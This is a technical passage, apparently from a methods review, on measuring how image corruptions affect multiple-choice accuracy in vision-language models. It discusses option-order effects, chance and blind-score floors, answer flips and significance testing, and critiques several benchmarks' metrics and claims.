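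Circular evaluation keeps selection bias from raising a score, but it doesn't recover the correct answers that a model loses to the bias. In the earlier example of a blurred bus, the model would get no credit, although PriDe recovered the right answer in every rotation. The model had extracted useful evidence from the picture, but it would get the same circular score as a model that had extracted none.

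Circular evaluation suits a test of how reliably a system gives the right answer, because a user would also receive the wrong answers caused by a model's bias toward certain option positions. When it is used to measure how much a corruption harms perception, the score combines the loss of visual information with the growing influence of that bias.

The method also does not change the format of the list. Rosenthal and colleagues found that circular evaluation reduced the effect of option order, but the format effects described earlier remained. On A-OKVQA, no model kept a stable rank across the 48 formats. On MMBench, the best model stayed first, but the models below it changed rank.

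### Other ways to handle option order

The simplest alternative is to run the same rotations and average the results. In the apple example, the model would get 75% instead of 0. Averaging removes the effect of the key's position without the all-or-nothing rule. But like circular evaluation, it doesn't recover answers lost to bias, and the model gets 25% on the blurred bus question.

A test can also use every possible order of the options. Rotations put each option in every slot, but they mostly keep the same neighbours. In the apple example, "3" directly follows "4" in three of the four lists, so a model that tends to pick the option after a tempting one could still be affected. Four options have 24 orders, which include every combination of neighbours, but ten options have more than 3.6 million, so only a random sample is practical.

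Asking each question once, with its options in random order, requires the fewest model calls. This stops a model's preference for one answer slot from systematically raising or lowering its score across the whole test, but the model can still answer individual questions differently in another order. An and colleagues used this method for their main results, and their claim that it eliminates "any bias from answer ordering" is too strong, because their own circular results show such differences. A tester can also place the correct answer in each slot equally often, which removes the remaining imbalance without extra model calls.

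The table compares the methods for four-option questions. The last column uses the model that slips independently, with $p$ falling from 0.95 to 0.90.

| Method | Replies per question | Model that always picks one slot | Random guessing | Drop reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 25% | 25% | 5 points |
| Average over rotations | 4 | 25% | 25% | 5 points |
| Average over all orders | 24 | 25% | 25% | 5 points |
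| Circular evaluation | 1 to 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 16 points |
| Every order must be right | 1 to 24 | 0% | almost 0% | 21 points |

A model that guesses the same answer text wherever it appears in the list keeps its score under all five orders. Requiring a correct answer in every order also makes the test stricter with each order added, whereas averaging across orders only makes the score more precise.

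For a corruption test, average accuracy over rotations seems the better main measure, since the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on how many passes the tester ran. A tester who has run all the rotations can also compute the circular score from the same replies. Reporting both would show whether a corruption makes the model wrong in every order of the options or only in some.

### Are the VLM-RobustBench questions rotated copies?

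The development split that Saxena and colleagues sampled seems too large for MMBench. It has 4,329 rows, whereas Liu and colleagues' figures imply about 1,287 questions, which gives 3.4 rows per question. MMBench questions have two to four options, so we would expect roughly this ratio if the file contained each question once per rotation.

That is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, because Saxena and colleagues don't say which edition of MMBench they used, and another edition might have a different number of questions. Counting the rows that share an image and a question would settle the matter.

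If the rows are rotated copies, a random 20% of them would contain only about 670 different questions, and the other 200 or so rows would repeat one of these in another order. Scoring each row separately then has several consequences:

- The result is single-pass accuracy, roughly an average over rotations. One shouldn't compare the reported 85.3% to 90.7% with circular scores on MMBench, which could be several points lower for the same models.
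- The key is equally often in each available slot of a question across the full file, so a favourite letter gives little advantage.
- A four-option question has twice as many rows as a two-option one, and therefore twice the weight.
- The scores are somewhat less precise than 869 separate questions would make them. For an accuracy of 88%, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 2.2 points to at most 2.7.

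This sample can't give a circular score, because it would include all four copies of only about one question in 600. Drawing whole questions instead of rows would solve this. About 257 questions with all their rotations would require nearly the same number of replies as the 869 rows, and would give the average, the circular score and the model's preference for each slot. However, the average would be less precise, with a margin of error of up to 4 points, because the sample would contain fewer different questions.

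## What does a model score when the image tells it nothing?

As a corruption gets worse, multiple-choice accuracy falls towards a floor well above zero. The height of that floor determines whether a 26-point drop is a modest loss or more than half of the accuracy the model could lose.

Testers use two floors. The chance floor is the expected score of uniform random guessing, 1/K for a question with K options, and depends only on the test. The blind floor is a given model's score on the same questions without the image. It varies by model, and testers have to measure it.

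If the questions have different numbers of options, the chance floor is an average over all $N$ questions, where $K_i$ is the number of options for question $i$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K_i}$$

For the 2023 edition of MMBench, *ChEF* gives a chance floor of 27.6%.

### Why do blind models beat chance?

The blind floor is usually higher than the chance floor because a model without the image can still read the question and the options.

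One source of correct answers is knowledge of the world. COCO-VQA, an early set of open questions about photographs, includes 73 questions about what colour the trees are. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering*, the most common answer is green in 70 of these cases. A model could therefore usually get this question right by answering green, without seeing the photographs.

The wording of a question also hints at the answer. People tend to ask about things that are in the image, so answering "yes" to every COCO-VQA question that begins with "Is there" scores 85.2% on those questions.

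Models can score well above chance without the image on free-text questions too, where chance is close to zero. A model that saw only the questions scored 49.6% on COCO-VQA, when the best system with access to the images scored 66.5%.

The third source of help, the list of options, exists only in multiple choice. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) includes an example question that asks what a sign says. Its four options are versions of the same Vietnamese warning, but one calls the area safe instead of dangerous, and another has "KHONA" where the other three have "KHONG". Someone who suspects that the question writer made the wrong options by altering the correct one would discard those two and guess between the rest. If the suspicion is correct, they would be right half the time without seeing the sign or knowing Vietnamese.

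The classic measurement of how well a model scores without the image uses Visual7W, which has four options per question. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016), a model that saw only the options, without the image or the question, chose the correct answer 52.9% of the time, more than twice the 25% expected by chance. The wrong options came from people who had answered the question without seeing the image, while the correct answers described real photographs. The two kinds of answer evidently differ in ways that a model can learn.

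That model learned what correct Visual7W answers look like from about 70,000 training questions. A current general-purpose model may not have been trained on the benchmark it is tested on, so 52.9% shows how much a list of answer choices can reveal but is not an estimate for today's tests.

### How high is the blind floor today?

For VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues ran every model once without images, leaving the question and options in place. They report the result as Visual Gain, which is the difference between clean accuracy and blind accuracy:

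$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$$

Subtracting the Visual Gain from the clean score gives the blind score. For Qwen3-VL-4B, this is 88.4 − 48.2 = 40.2% on MMBench and 31.5 − 7.1 = 24.4% on the ten-option MMMU-Pro. The table shows the same calculation for all nine models that answer directly.

| Model | MMBench, clean | MMBench, blind | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, blind |
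|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 40.2% | 31.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 43.0% | 40.7% | 23.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 41.4% | 37.3% | 25.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 38.3% | 41.0% | 26.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 26.9% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 44.9% | 31.8% | 19.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 40.0% | 31.2% | 23.8% |
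| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 41.2% | 33.0% | 22.2% |

With no visual information, the models average about 41% on MMBench and 24% on MMMU-Pro. Random guessing would score roughly 25 to 28% and 10%, respectively.

The MMBench figure is surprisingly high, given that Liu and colleagues had filtered out questions that don't need the image. GPT-4's blind score of 2.9% isn't comparable because it used circular evaluation, but the MMBench figure is still about 14 points above random guessing. Newer models may be better at using the cues that remain after filtering, and some may have seen the questions during training, since MMBench has been public since 2023. The blind scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Measuring how much of the gain comes from the options would take another run with the questions deleted.

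Larger models don't seem to have higher blind scores on MMMU-Pro. From the 4B to the 30B Qwen model, clean accuracy rises by about 9 points, while blind accuracy stays at around 24%.

Saxena and colleagues treat a low Visual Gain as a sign that a test is easier to solve from language alone. They conclude that MMMU-Pro, with an average gain of 11.9 points against 46.7 on MMBench, lets models rely on what they know from text. The blind scores don't support this conclusion very well. Without images, the models get three quarters of the MMMU-Pro questions wrong, and their blind score is at least as far above chance on MMBench (about 14 to 16 points, depending on the chance floor) as on MMMU-Pro (14 points). The clean scores differ greatly, and the gain on MMMU-Pro is small mainly because the models can't answer most of its questions even when they see the image.

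### Measuring a drop from the floor up

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = k + (1-k)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Solving for $k$ gives the chance-corrected score:

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Acc} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

A model at the chance floor gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1.

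Qwen3-VL-4B's worst result on MMBench can serve as an example. Severe upsampling lowers its accuracy by 26.3 points, from 88.4% to 62.1%. With four options per question, the corrected scores are

$$\frac{0.884 - 0.25}{0.75} = 84.5\%, \qquad \frac{0.621 - 0.25}{0.75} = 49.5\%$$

The corrected drop is 35 points, which is 41% of the corrected clean score.

*ChEF* has a measure called Relative Robustness for Multi-Choice, which gives the share of the above-chance score that survives a corruption:

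$$\mathrm{RRM} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{chance}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{chance}}}$$

In the example, this is 37.1/63.4, or 59%. The ratio is the same correction in another form, because dividing one chance-corrected score by another cancels the factor $1 - 1/K$. The share of the score that survives and the share that is lost add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

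Saxena and colleagues use the blind floor instead. Their relative corruption error divides the accuracy drop by the Visual Gain:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}} \times 100\%$$

At 0%, the corruption has not lowered the model's score. At 100%, the model scores no higher with the corrupted image than with no image, and above 100% it scores lower.

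The table applies each floor to the same drop of 26.3 points.

| Floor | Clean score above the floor | Corrupted score above the floor | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0%) | 88.4 points | 62.1 points | 30% |
| Chance, four options (25%) | 63.4 points | 37.1 points | 41% |
| Chance, *ChEF*'s figure (27.6%) | 60.8 points | 34.5 points | 43% |
| Blind (40.2%) | 48.2 points | 21.9 points | 55% |

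All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who uses the model for this kind of question loses 30% of the right answers, while the image's contribution falls by 55%.

### When does the floor change the result?

The choice of floor matters most in comparisons between tests. The next table shows what severe upsampling does to the nine models on average.

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
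|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 30.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Share of the clean score lost | 35% | 24% |
| Share lost above the chance floor | 49% | 33% |
| Share lost above the blind floor | 66% | 73% |

The corruption causes a raw drop over three times as large on MMBench as on MMMU-Pro, but it removes a slightly larger share of the image's contribution on MMMU-Pro, measured from the blind floor (the score without the image). Models lose few points on MMMU-Pro because the image added few to begin with. The chance correction doesn't reveal this because it doesn't account for the answers models get from text.

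The same problem affects comparisons between models. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-30B loses about 14 points in its worst setting and Qwen3-VL-4B loses only 7.4. But the larger model's Visual Gain is 17.0 points and the smaller one's is 7.1, so the smaller model had less to lose, and the difference in their drops doesn't mean the larger model is twice as fragile. In their worst settings, seven of the nine models score within about 3 points of their blind scores. Picking the worst of 133 settings exaggerates how close they come a little, because it favours settings with unlucky results. Still, a model's worst-case drop on this test depends a good deal on how much it gained from the image.

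On MMBench, every model stays at least 10 points above its blind score, even in its worst setting. Most settings are far milder. At the highest severity, the average corruption removes 9.7% of the Visual Gain on MMBench and 13.0% on MMMU-Pro.

The blind floor can also change which of two models seems more robust. Under severe upsampling, InternVL3.5-8B loses 31.7 points and InternVL3.5-14B loses 29.4. The 14B model also loses slightly less of its score above the chance floor (48% against 49%), but it loses more of its score above the blind floor (66% against 62%). This reversal comes from a difference of about 4 points between the two blind scores, each of which has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so it would be unwise to rank the models on this basis.

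### What can go wrong with these corrections?

Chance correction treats every wrong guess as a choice among all the options, but a damaged image often lets a viewer rule some of them out. In the earlier example of a blurred bus with the options 43, 7, 120 and 15, a viewer who can count the digits but can't read any bus number scores 50%, or 33% after chance correction. The corrected score therefore doesn't measure the share of questions a model could answer without the list of options.

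The blind floor may be too low, because a model without an image may reply that it can't see anything, and the scorer may count that reply as wrong. If this happened in 20% of Qwen3-VL-4B's blind MMBench replies, and the model would have been right on those questions as often as on the others, its blind floor would be 50.3% instead of 40.2%. The share lost to upsampling would then be 69% instead of 55%. Testers who use the blind floor should report how many blind replies gave no answer letter.

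A more serious problem is dividing by a small number. Saxena and colleagues describe two corruptions as "truly adversarial" because their relative corruption error is above 100%. These are severe upsampling and severe elastic distortion, which warps the image, and both results are for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro. In each case, the drop is 7.4 points and the Visual Gain is 7.1:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{7.4}{7.1} \times 100\% = 104\%$$

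The model scores 24.1% with the corrupted images and 24.4% with none. That gap of 0.3 points amounts to one or two questions.

The drop and the Visual Gain probably differ by just one question. Saxena and colleagues report a sample of 532 MMMU-Pro questions, but two of their clean scores, 31.5% and 40.7%, don't match any whole number of right answers out of 532. All nine clean scores do fit a total of 324. If the scores are based on 324 questions, the drop is 24 questions and the Visual Gain is 23. The preprint doesn't explain the difference between the two totals.

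With so few questions, the Visual Gain is very uncertain. If removing the image changes a quarter of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the 95% margin of error on a gain of 7.1 points is about 5.4 points. The true gain could then be from about 2 to 12 points. With the drop held at 7.4 points, the relative corruption error could be as low as 60% or higher than 400%. This result doesn't show that the corrupted images are worse than no image. Calling it "adversarial" is also confusing, since nobody searched for a change that would fool this model.

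Dividing by a small Visual Gain also magnifies ordinary differences. Averaged over all 133 settings, Gemma-3-12B loses 24.2% of its Visual Gain on MMMU-Pro (about 2.6 points), and InternVL3.5-8B loses 16.5% (about 2.3 points). Qwen3-VL-4B's average loss of −6.8% on the same test is a rise of only half a point, which is small enough to come from answers flipping at random near the floor.

*ChEF*'s measure can fail in a stranger way. In its standard results on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the 2023 model Kosmos-2 scored 34.6%, while random choice scores 35.8%. Suppose a corruption test started from that score and the corruption lowered it to 33.4%. The result would be

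$$\mathrm{RRM} = \frac{33.4 - 35.8}{34.6 - 35.8} = \frac{-2.4}{-1.2} = 200\%$$

The model has lost accuracy, but the measure shows its above-chance performance doubling. A tester can avoid such results by leaving out models whose clean score isn't clearly above the floor. Saxena and colleagues note that every Visual Gain in their study is above 7 points, so they never divide by zero. But the Qwen3-VL-4B result shows that 7 points is too little for a precise ratio on a test of this size.

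Reporting the clean, corrupted and blind scores next to the ratio would solve much of this problem. Readers could then see that the 104% ratio refers to scores of 24.1% and 24.4%.

### Is a ruined image the same as no image?

Relative corruption error places every corrupted image on a scale from the clean image to no image, but a corrupted image can also contain false information. If blur makes the 43 on a bus look like 48, a model that relies on the image will choose 48. Without the image, it would guess and sometimes be right.

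Two hypothetical corruptions each leave half of the MMBench questions exactly as easy as before for Qwen3-VL-4B, which gets 88.4% of them right. In the other half, one corruption turns each image uniform grey, and the model answers as if it had no image. The other corruption makes a distractor look correct, so the model always chooses it and gets every question in that half wrong.

| What happens to half of the images | Accuracy on that half | Overall accuracy | Relative corruption error |
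|---|---|---|---|
| They become blank | 40.2% | 64.3% | 50% |
| They become misleading | 0% | 44.2% | 92% |

In the second case, the corrupted images seem nearly useless, although half of them are as useful as before. A relative corruption error near 100% can therefore mean either that the model gets no information from any corrupted image or that correct and false information roughly cancel out.

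Conversely, a model that scores above its blind floor may still be misled on many questions if it gets enough of the others right.

Some corruptions are much more likely to mislead than others. A black rectangle over the bus number hides it, and the model can often detect that something is missing. Mirroring a photograph reverses left and right without hiding anything. To check whether a corruption misleads the model or only hides information, a tester can look at the questions the model gets right without the image. The model should still get most of these right if the corruption only hides information, so if it gets many wrong, the image is probably misleading it. This check needs only the stored replies from the blind and corrupted runs, though a few answers will change for no clear reason.

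### Do models expect the floor?

Kim and Moon asked models to predict their own accuracy on damaged images, and the results show how easy it is to overlook the score a model gets when the image tells it nothing. For each level of damage, the prompt contained three example questions with images damaged to that level, and the model estimated what percentage of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. Kim and Moon repeated this with three sets of examples and three wordings, averaged the nine estimates, and compared the predicted drops in accuracy with the drops on real questions.

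The questions covered four tasks: reading text, finding small objects in large images, recognising attributes such as colour, and reading values from charts. The damage had five levels, and the worst were extreme. The strongest blur had a standard deviation of 6.4% of the image's shorter side, or 32 pixels for a photograph whose shorter side is 500 pixels. The strongest Gaussian blur in VLM-RobustBench has a radius of 2.5 pixels. The strongest occlusion covered 95% of the image with grey rectangles. Kim and Moon chose the levels in a pilot so that accuracy would fall in roughly even steps towards chance.

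The counts below are for 25 open models.

| Damage | Models that predict a fall of at least 10 points | Models that predict a larger drop than they show |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 24 | 23 |
| Occlusion | 23 | 18 |
| Noise | 22 | 13 |
| JPEG compression | 12 | 9 |

Nearly all the models predict that blur and occlusion will lower their accuracy, and most overestimate the drop. They often predict an accuracy of zero, but on multiple-choice questions their accuracy falls only to the level of guessing.

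Part of this error comes from the answer format. Suppose a model scores 80% on clean four-option questions, predicts 0% for the strongest blur, and then scores 25%. It predicted a drop of 80 points but its score fell by 55, so it seems to be wrong by 25 points. After correction for chance, its scores are 73% and 0%, a drop of 73 points. The prediction was almost right about how much the model would be able to see, but it did not account for correct guesses among the four options.

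This can't explain the errors on every task. The example questions suggest that text reading and most chart reading require free-text answers, so a prediction near zero could be correct for those questions. The counts in the table combine all four tasks, so they don't show how much of the excess comes from the multiple-choice tasks.

Kim and Moon also predicted each model's drop from the average drop of the other open models. This was more accurate than the model's own prediction for all 25 models under blur, occlusion and noise, and for 24 under JPEG compression. The strongest proprietary models came much closer to matching this accuracy. Across the four kinds of damage, GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions were 2 points further from the actual drops than the average of the other models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 3 points further, compared with 15 points for the open models.

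The comparison favors the other models' average, however, because that average comes from real test scores, which already include lucky guesses. A model that predicts how much it will see has to add those guesses to its estimate. Comparing the predictions with chance-corrected scores as well would show how many models mispredict what they can see and how many only leave out the points expected from guessing.

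## Why does accuracy sometimes rise when the image gets worse?

When a tester corrupts the images, some of the model's answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between these two counts, so accuracy rises if the second is larger.

### Harmful and helpful flips

Saxena and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a harmful flip and a change from wrong to right a helpful flip. If $\mathrm{Flip}^{+}$ and $\mathrm{Flip}^{-}$ are the shares of all questions that flip in each direction, the accuracy drop is

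$$\Delta = \mathrm{Flip}^{+} - \mathrm{Flip}^{-}$$

Under severe upsampling, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B changes from a right answer to a wrong one on 32.4% of MMBench questions (harmful flips) and from wrong to right on 2.2% (helpful flips), so its accuracy falls by only 30.2 points. In a sample of 869 questions, that is about 282 correct answers lost and 19 gained.

Most corruptions are much milder, and with these the two kinds of flip are closer in number. The table gives averages over the nine models that answer directly.

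| Test and severity | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.79% | 1.05% | 0.74 |
| MMBench, middle | 3.37% | 1.49% | 1.88 |
| MMBench, high | 6.33% | 1.78% | 4.55 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.16% | 1.74% | 0.42 |
| MMMU-Pro, middle | 3.20% | 2.31% | 0.89 |
| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.47% | 2.82% | 1.65 |

At high severity on MMBench, models lose more than three correct answers for every one they gain, so the drop in accuracy reflects most of the losses. At low severity on MMMU-Pro, they gain four for every five they lose, so accuracy drops by only 0.42 points even though almost 4% of the questions change between right and wrong.

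### Why does a list of options produce helpful flips?

Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and guesses among $K$ options, once with the clean image and once, independently, with the corrupted one. The chance that it goes from wrong to right is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\frac{1}{K}$$

and the chance that it goes from right to wrong is the same. With four options, each is 18.8%, and with ten options 9%. If the model instead had to guess a bus number between 1 and 999 without a list, each would be about 0.1%. Guessing from a short list therefore produces many flips in both directions that cancel on average, but in any one run the helpful ones may come out ahead.

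When two options have almost the same probability, a slight change in the image can switch a model's answer from one to the other. The direct-answer models of Saxena and colleagues can therefore behave much as if they were guessing at random, even though they don't sample their answers.

A short list of options also helps a model that chose wrongly on the clean image. If corruption makes it switch to another of the $K$ options at random, it picks the correct one with probability $1/(K-1)$, which is one in three with four options and one in nine with ten. The results roughly fit this. The nine models get about 12% of the MMBench questions wrong on clean images, and severe corruption turns 15% of those errors into right answers. On the ten-option MMMU-Pro, they get 64% wrong, and only 4.4% of those errors turn right. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. With free-text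 answers, the model has no short list to choose from, and one that misreads 43 as 48 is unlikely to arrive at 43 by misreading a blurred copy differently.

Some helpful flips may not be luck. Fog could hide a distracting background, for instance. The cause can't be identified from a single flip, so the test is whether helpful flips outnumber harmful ones by more than chance would explain.

### A model that improved in three settings out of four

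In the most striking case in VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on MMMU-Pro than it did with clean images in 74.4% of the 133 corrupted settings. Saxena and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the model barely relies on the images in this test. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the images didn't matter, corruption should change answers from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. The images also matter somewhat, since the model scores 7.1 points lower without them than with clean images.

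The gains are also tiny. On average, a corruption changes 2.4% of the answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right. If the scores are based on 324 questions, as the published percentages suggest, the model loses about eight correct answers and gains about nine.

Chance can produce gains in 99 of 133 settings because all the comparisons subtract the same clean score. If that score is slightly low by chance, almost every corruption appears to improve accuracy. Chance gains in that many settings would be nearly impossible if the settings were independent.

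Suppose a model scores two options almost equally on 20 questions, and has an even chance of getting each question right whenever the image changes. On the clean images, it gets 8 of them right. Each corrupted run then has about a 75% chance of getting more than 8 right, so about three quarters of the corruption settings would show a gain, even though no corruption helps.

The other models' results are consistent with this explanation. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher than in the clean run in 51% of settings for Molmo2-8B, 12% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 3% for Gemma-3-12B. Real differences in robustness surely contribute to this spread, but luck in the clean run could too. Luck can raise or lower the clean score, and a lucky clean run may have made Gemma look more fragile than it is.

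A tester could measure this luck by making several versions of the clean images with changes too small to matter, such as a one-pixel shift, and using the average score as the baseline. Automatic contrast adjustment already comes close to such a control, since on MMBench it changes only 0.2% of the questions from right to wrong and 0.2% from wrong to right.

### BENCH-C and its 28 gains

Most flips come from a minority of questions, because many questions get the same answer however the image is damaged. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, therefore built a test, BENCH-C, out of questions whose answers do change. (The current version of the paper has the title *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*.) They selected the questions as follows:

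1. They drew about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing sets, including MMBench, with roughly 200 for each type of task.
2. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities to each image, and had three small models answer every version.
3. For each corruption, they measured how much a model's answer varied across the five severities. If $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that went to option $k$, the inconsistency is

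$$\frac{1-\sum_k \pi_k^2}{1-1/K}$$

4. They averaged this over corruptions and models, and removed every question with a score of zero, which left 1,750.
5. They ranked the rest by inconsistency and by how different each question was from those already chosen, and kept the 849 that scored above the mean.

With four options, a model that answers A at all five severities has an inconsistency of 0, and one that answers A, A, A, B and C has 0.75.

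This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it also makes flips more common than in an ordinary test. The current version reports 12.04% harmful and 4.82% helpful flips across the 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate on a typical set of questions.

The first version lists 28 cases in which a corruption at the lowest severity raised a model's accuracy. That is about one in nine of the 247 combinations of 13 models and 19 corruptions. In 13 of the 28 cases, the model answered only one or two more questions correctly.

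### Is the largest gain more than chance?

The usual test for paired results like these is McNemar's test. It ignores the questions that were right both times or wrong both times, since they say nothing about which condition is better, and asks whether the flips are evenly split. If the corruption has no overall effect, each flip is like a coin toss between helpful and harmful. With $b$ helpful and $c$ harmful flips, the statistic is

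$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The largest gain belongs to Falcon2-VLM with a mild change in brightness, which raised its accuracy by 1.3 points through 40 helpful and 29 harmful flips. This gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-29)^2}{40+29} = \frac{121}{69} \approx 1.75$$

and a $p$-value of about 0.19. If brightness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still turn up in about one run out of five. (An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.23.) The other cases are weaker still, as these examples show:

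| Model and mild corruption | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-VLM, brightness | 40 | 29 | 0.19 |
| Emu3-Chat, snow | 30 | 22 | 0.27 |
| Idefics3-Llama3, spatter | 25 | 19 | 0.37 |
| Monkey-Chat, Gaussian blur | 48 | 41 | 0.46 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6, fog | 41 | 40 | 0.91 |

If anything, these $p$-values overstate the evidence for real gains, because picking the best of 247 results will turn up some good ones by chance. If corruption had no effect, about six of the 247 tests would show a gain with $p$ below 0.05, but none of the 28 gains does. This is probably because mild corruption slightly lowers accuracy overall, which makes chance gains less likely.

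However, the test doesn't prove that the gains are zero. The 95% interval for Falcon2-VLM runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.2. With 69 flips, the result would be significant only if the helpful flips outnumbered the harmful ones by at least 17, a gain of 2 points. A test with 849 questions would almost certainly miss a real benefit of half a point.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the two accuracies were treated as coming from different questions, they would have to differ by nearly 5 points to be significant. The paired test requires only the stored right-or-wrong result for every question, so papers on corruption could easily publish the two flip counts beside each drop. It assumes that the questions are independent. If a sample repeats the same question with its options rotated, as the MMBench sample in VLM-RobustBench may, the flips cluster and the $p$-values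 are too small.

### Can a worse image really help?

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* that models sometimes do better on images that people would consider degraded, which they call the "visual-quality paradox". They tested three models on images with Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, over the five corruptions on three of their question sets.

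| Model | MathVista (mathematics) | ScienceQA (questions with images) | TextVQA (reading text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | +1.1 | −0.3 | −3.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | +1.5 | +0.4 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −4.6 | −3.2 | −14.0 |

The gains occur only in the two older and weaker models. None of the five corruptions improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on any question set. On TextVQA, which is open-ended, every corruption lowered every model's score, as one would expect if the gains come from guessing among options. But TextVQA also depends on small print that blur destroys, so we can't tell whether the format or the task explains the losses.

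Some of the gains may be due to chance. The largest on ScienceQA is 0.9 points, for LLaVA-v1.6 with Gaussian noise. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 2,017 questions, so this is a net gain of 18 correct answers. It would be statistically significant only if fewer than 85 answers, or about 4%, had changed between right and wrong, and the results table doesn't give that number.

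The best candidate for a real effect is LLaVA-v1.6 on MathVista with fog, where accuracy rose from 26.5% to 30.7%. If the score comes from MathVista's usual subset of 1,000 questions, that is a net gain of 42 correct answers. This would be statistically significant if up to about 460 answers flipped between right and wrong, and even two unrelated sets of answers with these accuracies would produce only about 410 flips. The gain is therefore hard to explain by a few near-ties. However, it is the largest gain among the 105 comparisons in the table, and the same model lost accuracy on the same questions under both kinds of blur.

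Xing and colleagues also suggest that corruption can raise accuracy by suppressing irrelevant detail and making the model focus. They measured how the model distributes its attention over the image while answering a question, relative to its attention when asked for a general description. On ScienceQA, this relative attention generally became more concentrated as the corruption got stronger, and in one example it settled on the regions relevant to the question.

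However, these measurements come from LLaVA-v1.5, whose average accuracy on the ScienceQA image questions fell slightly, so more concentrated attention evidently didn't lead to better answers overall. Concentration also doesn't show that the attention is on the right part of the image, and one well-chosen example can't establish that it usually is. A second piece of evidence also comes from a single picture, of a germinating plant. The model's internal state at one point in the image decoded to "plants" with noise added and to unrelated words without it.

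Xing and colleagues then built a small module that learns to blur or sharpen each image for the model. With it, LLaVA-v1.5's score on MMMU rose by 2.7 points and its ScienceQA image score by 0.6. The method also adjusts the first two layers of the part of the model that processes the image, so the gains may not come from the blurring or sharpening, and they don't confirm that models have their own preferences about image quality.

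There are signs, too, that some of the scores are unreliable:

- The paper gives two clean scores for the unmodified LLaVA-v1.5 on the reasoning part of MME, a set of perception and reasoning tasks. One is 357.85 and the other 316.43. None of the five corruptions moved this score by as much as the difference between the two.
- When a restoration program had cleaned up the corrupted images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored exactly 0.00% on ScienceQA's image questions, for all five corruptions. Even random choice would get more than a third of them right. This looks like a fault in running the model or reading its replies, rather than an effect of the restored images.

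Chance seems a much better supported explanation for why accuracy rises in general than any benefit from degradation. It explains why most gains are small and why they become rarer in models that can answer more of the questions without guessing. Degradation could still help a particular model on a particular test, and the fog result is worth repeating with flip counts and more than one clean baseline.

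### What does the Robustness Alignment Score add?

Sui and colleagues also think most accuracy gains under mild corruption are illusory, but they base this on the probabilities a model assigns to the options. Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines two changes between the clean and the corrupted image.

The first is the change in uncertainty, $\Delta S$. Uncertainty is the entropy of the option probabilities $p_k$, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an even spread:

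$$S = \frac{-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

The second is the change in calibration error, $\Delta C$. For a single question, this error is the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$C = \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}=y] - \max_k p_k\,\big|$$

A model that is 90% sure has an error of 0.1 if it is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. The score is then

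$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a lower calibration error. The second is a penalty for overconfidence, when the model becomes surer while its calibration gets worse, and the third is a penalty for hesitation, when it becomes less sure although its calibration improves. The result lies between −2 and 1.

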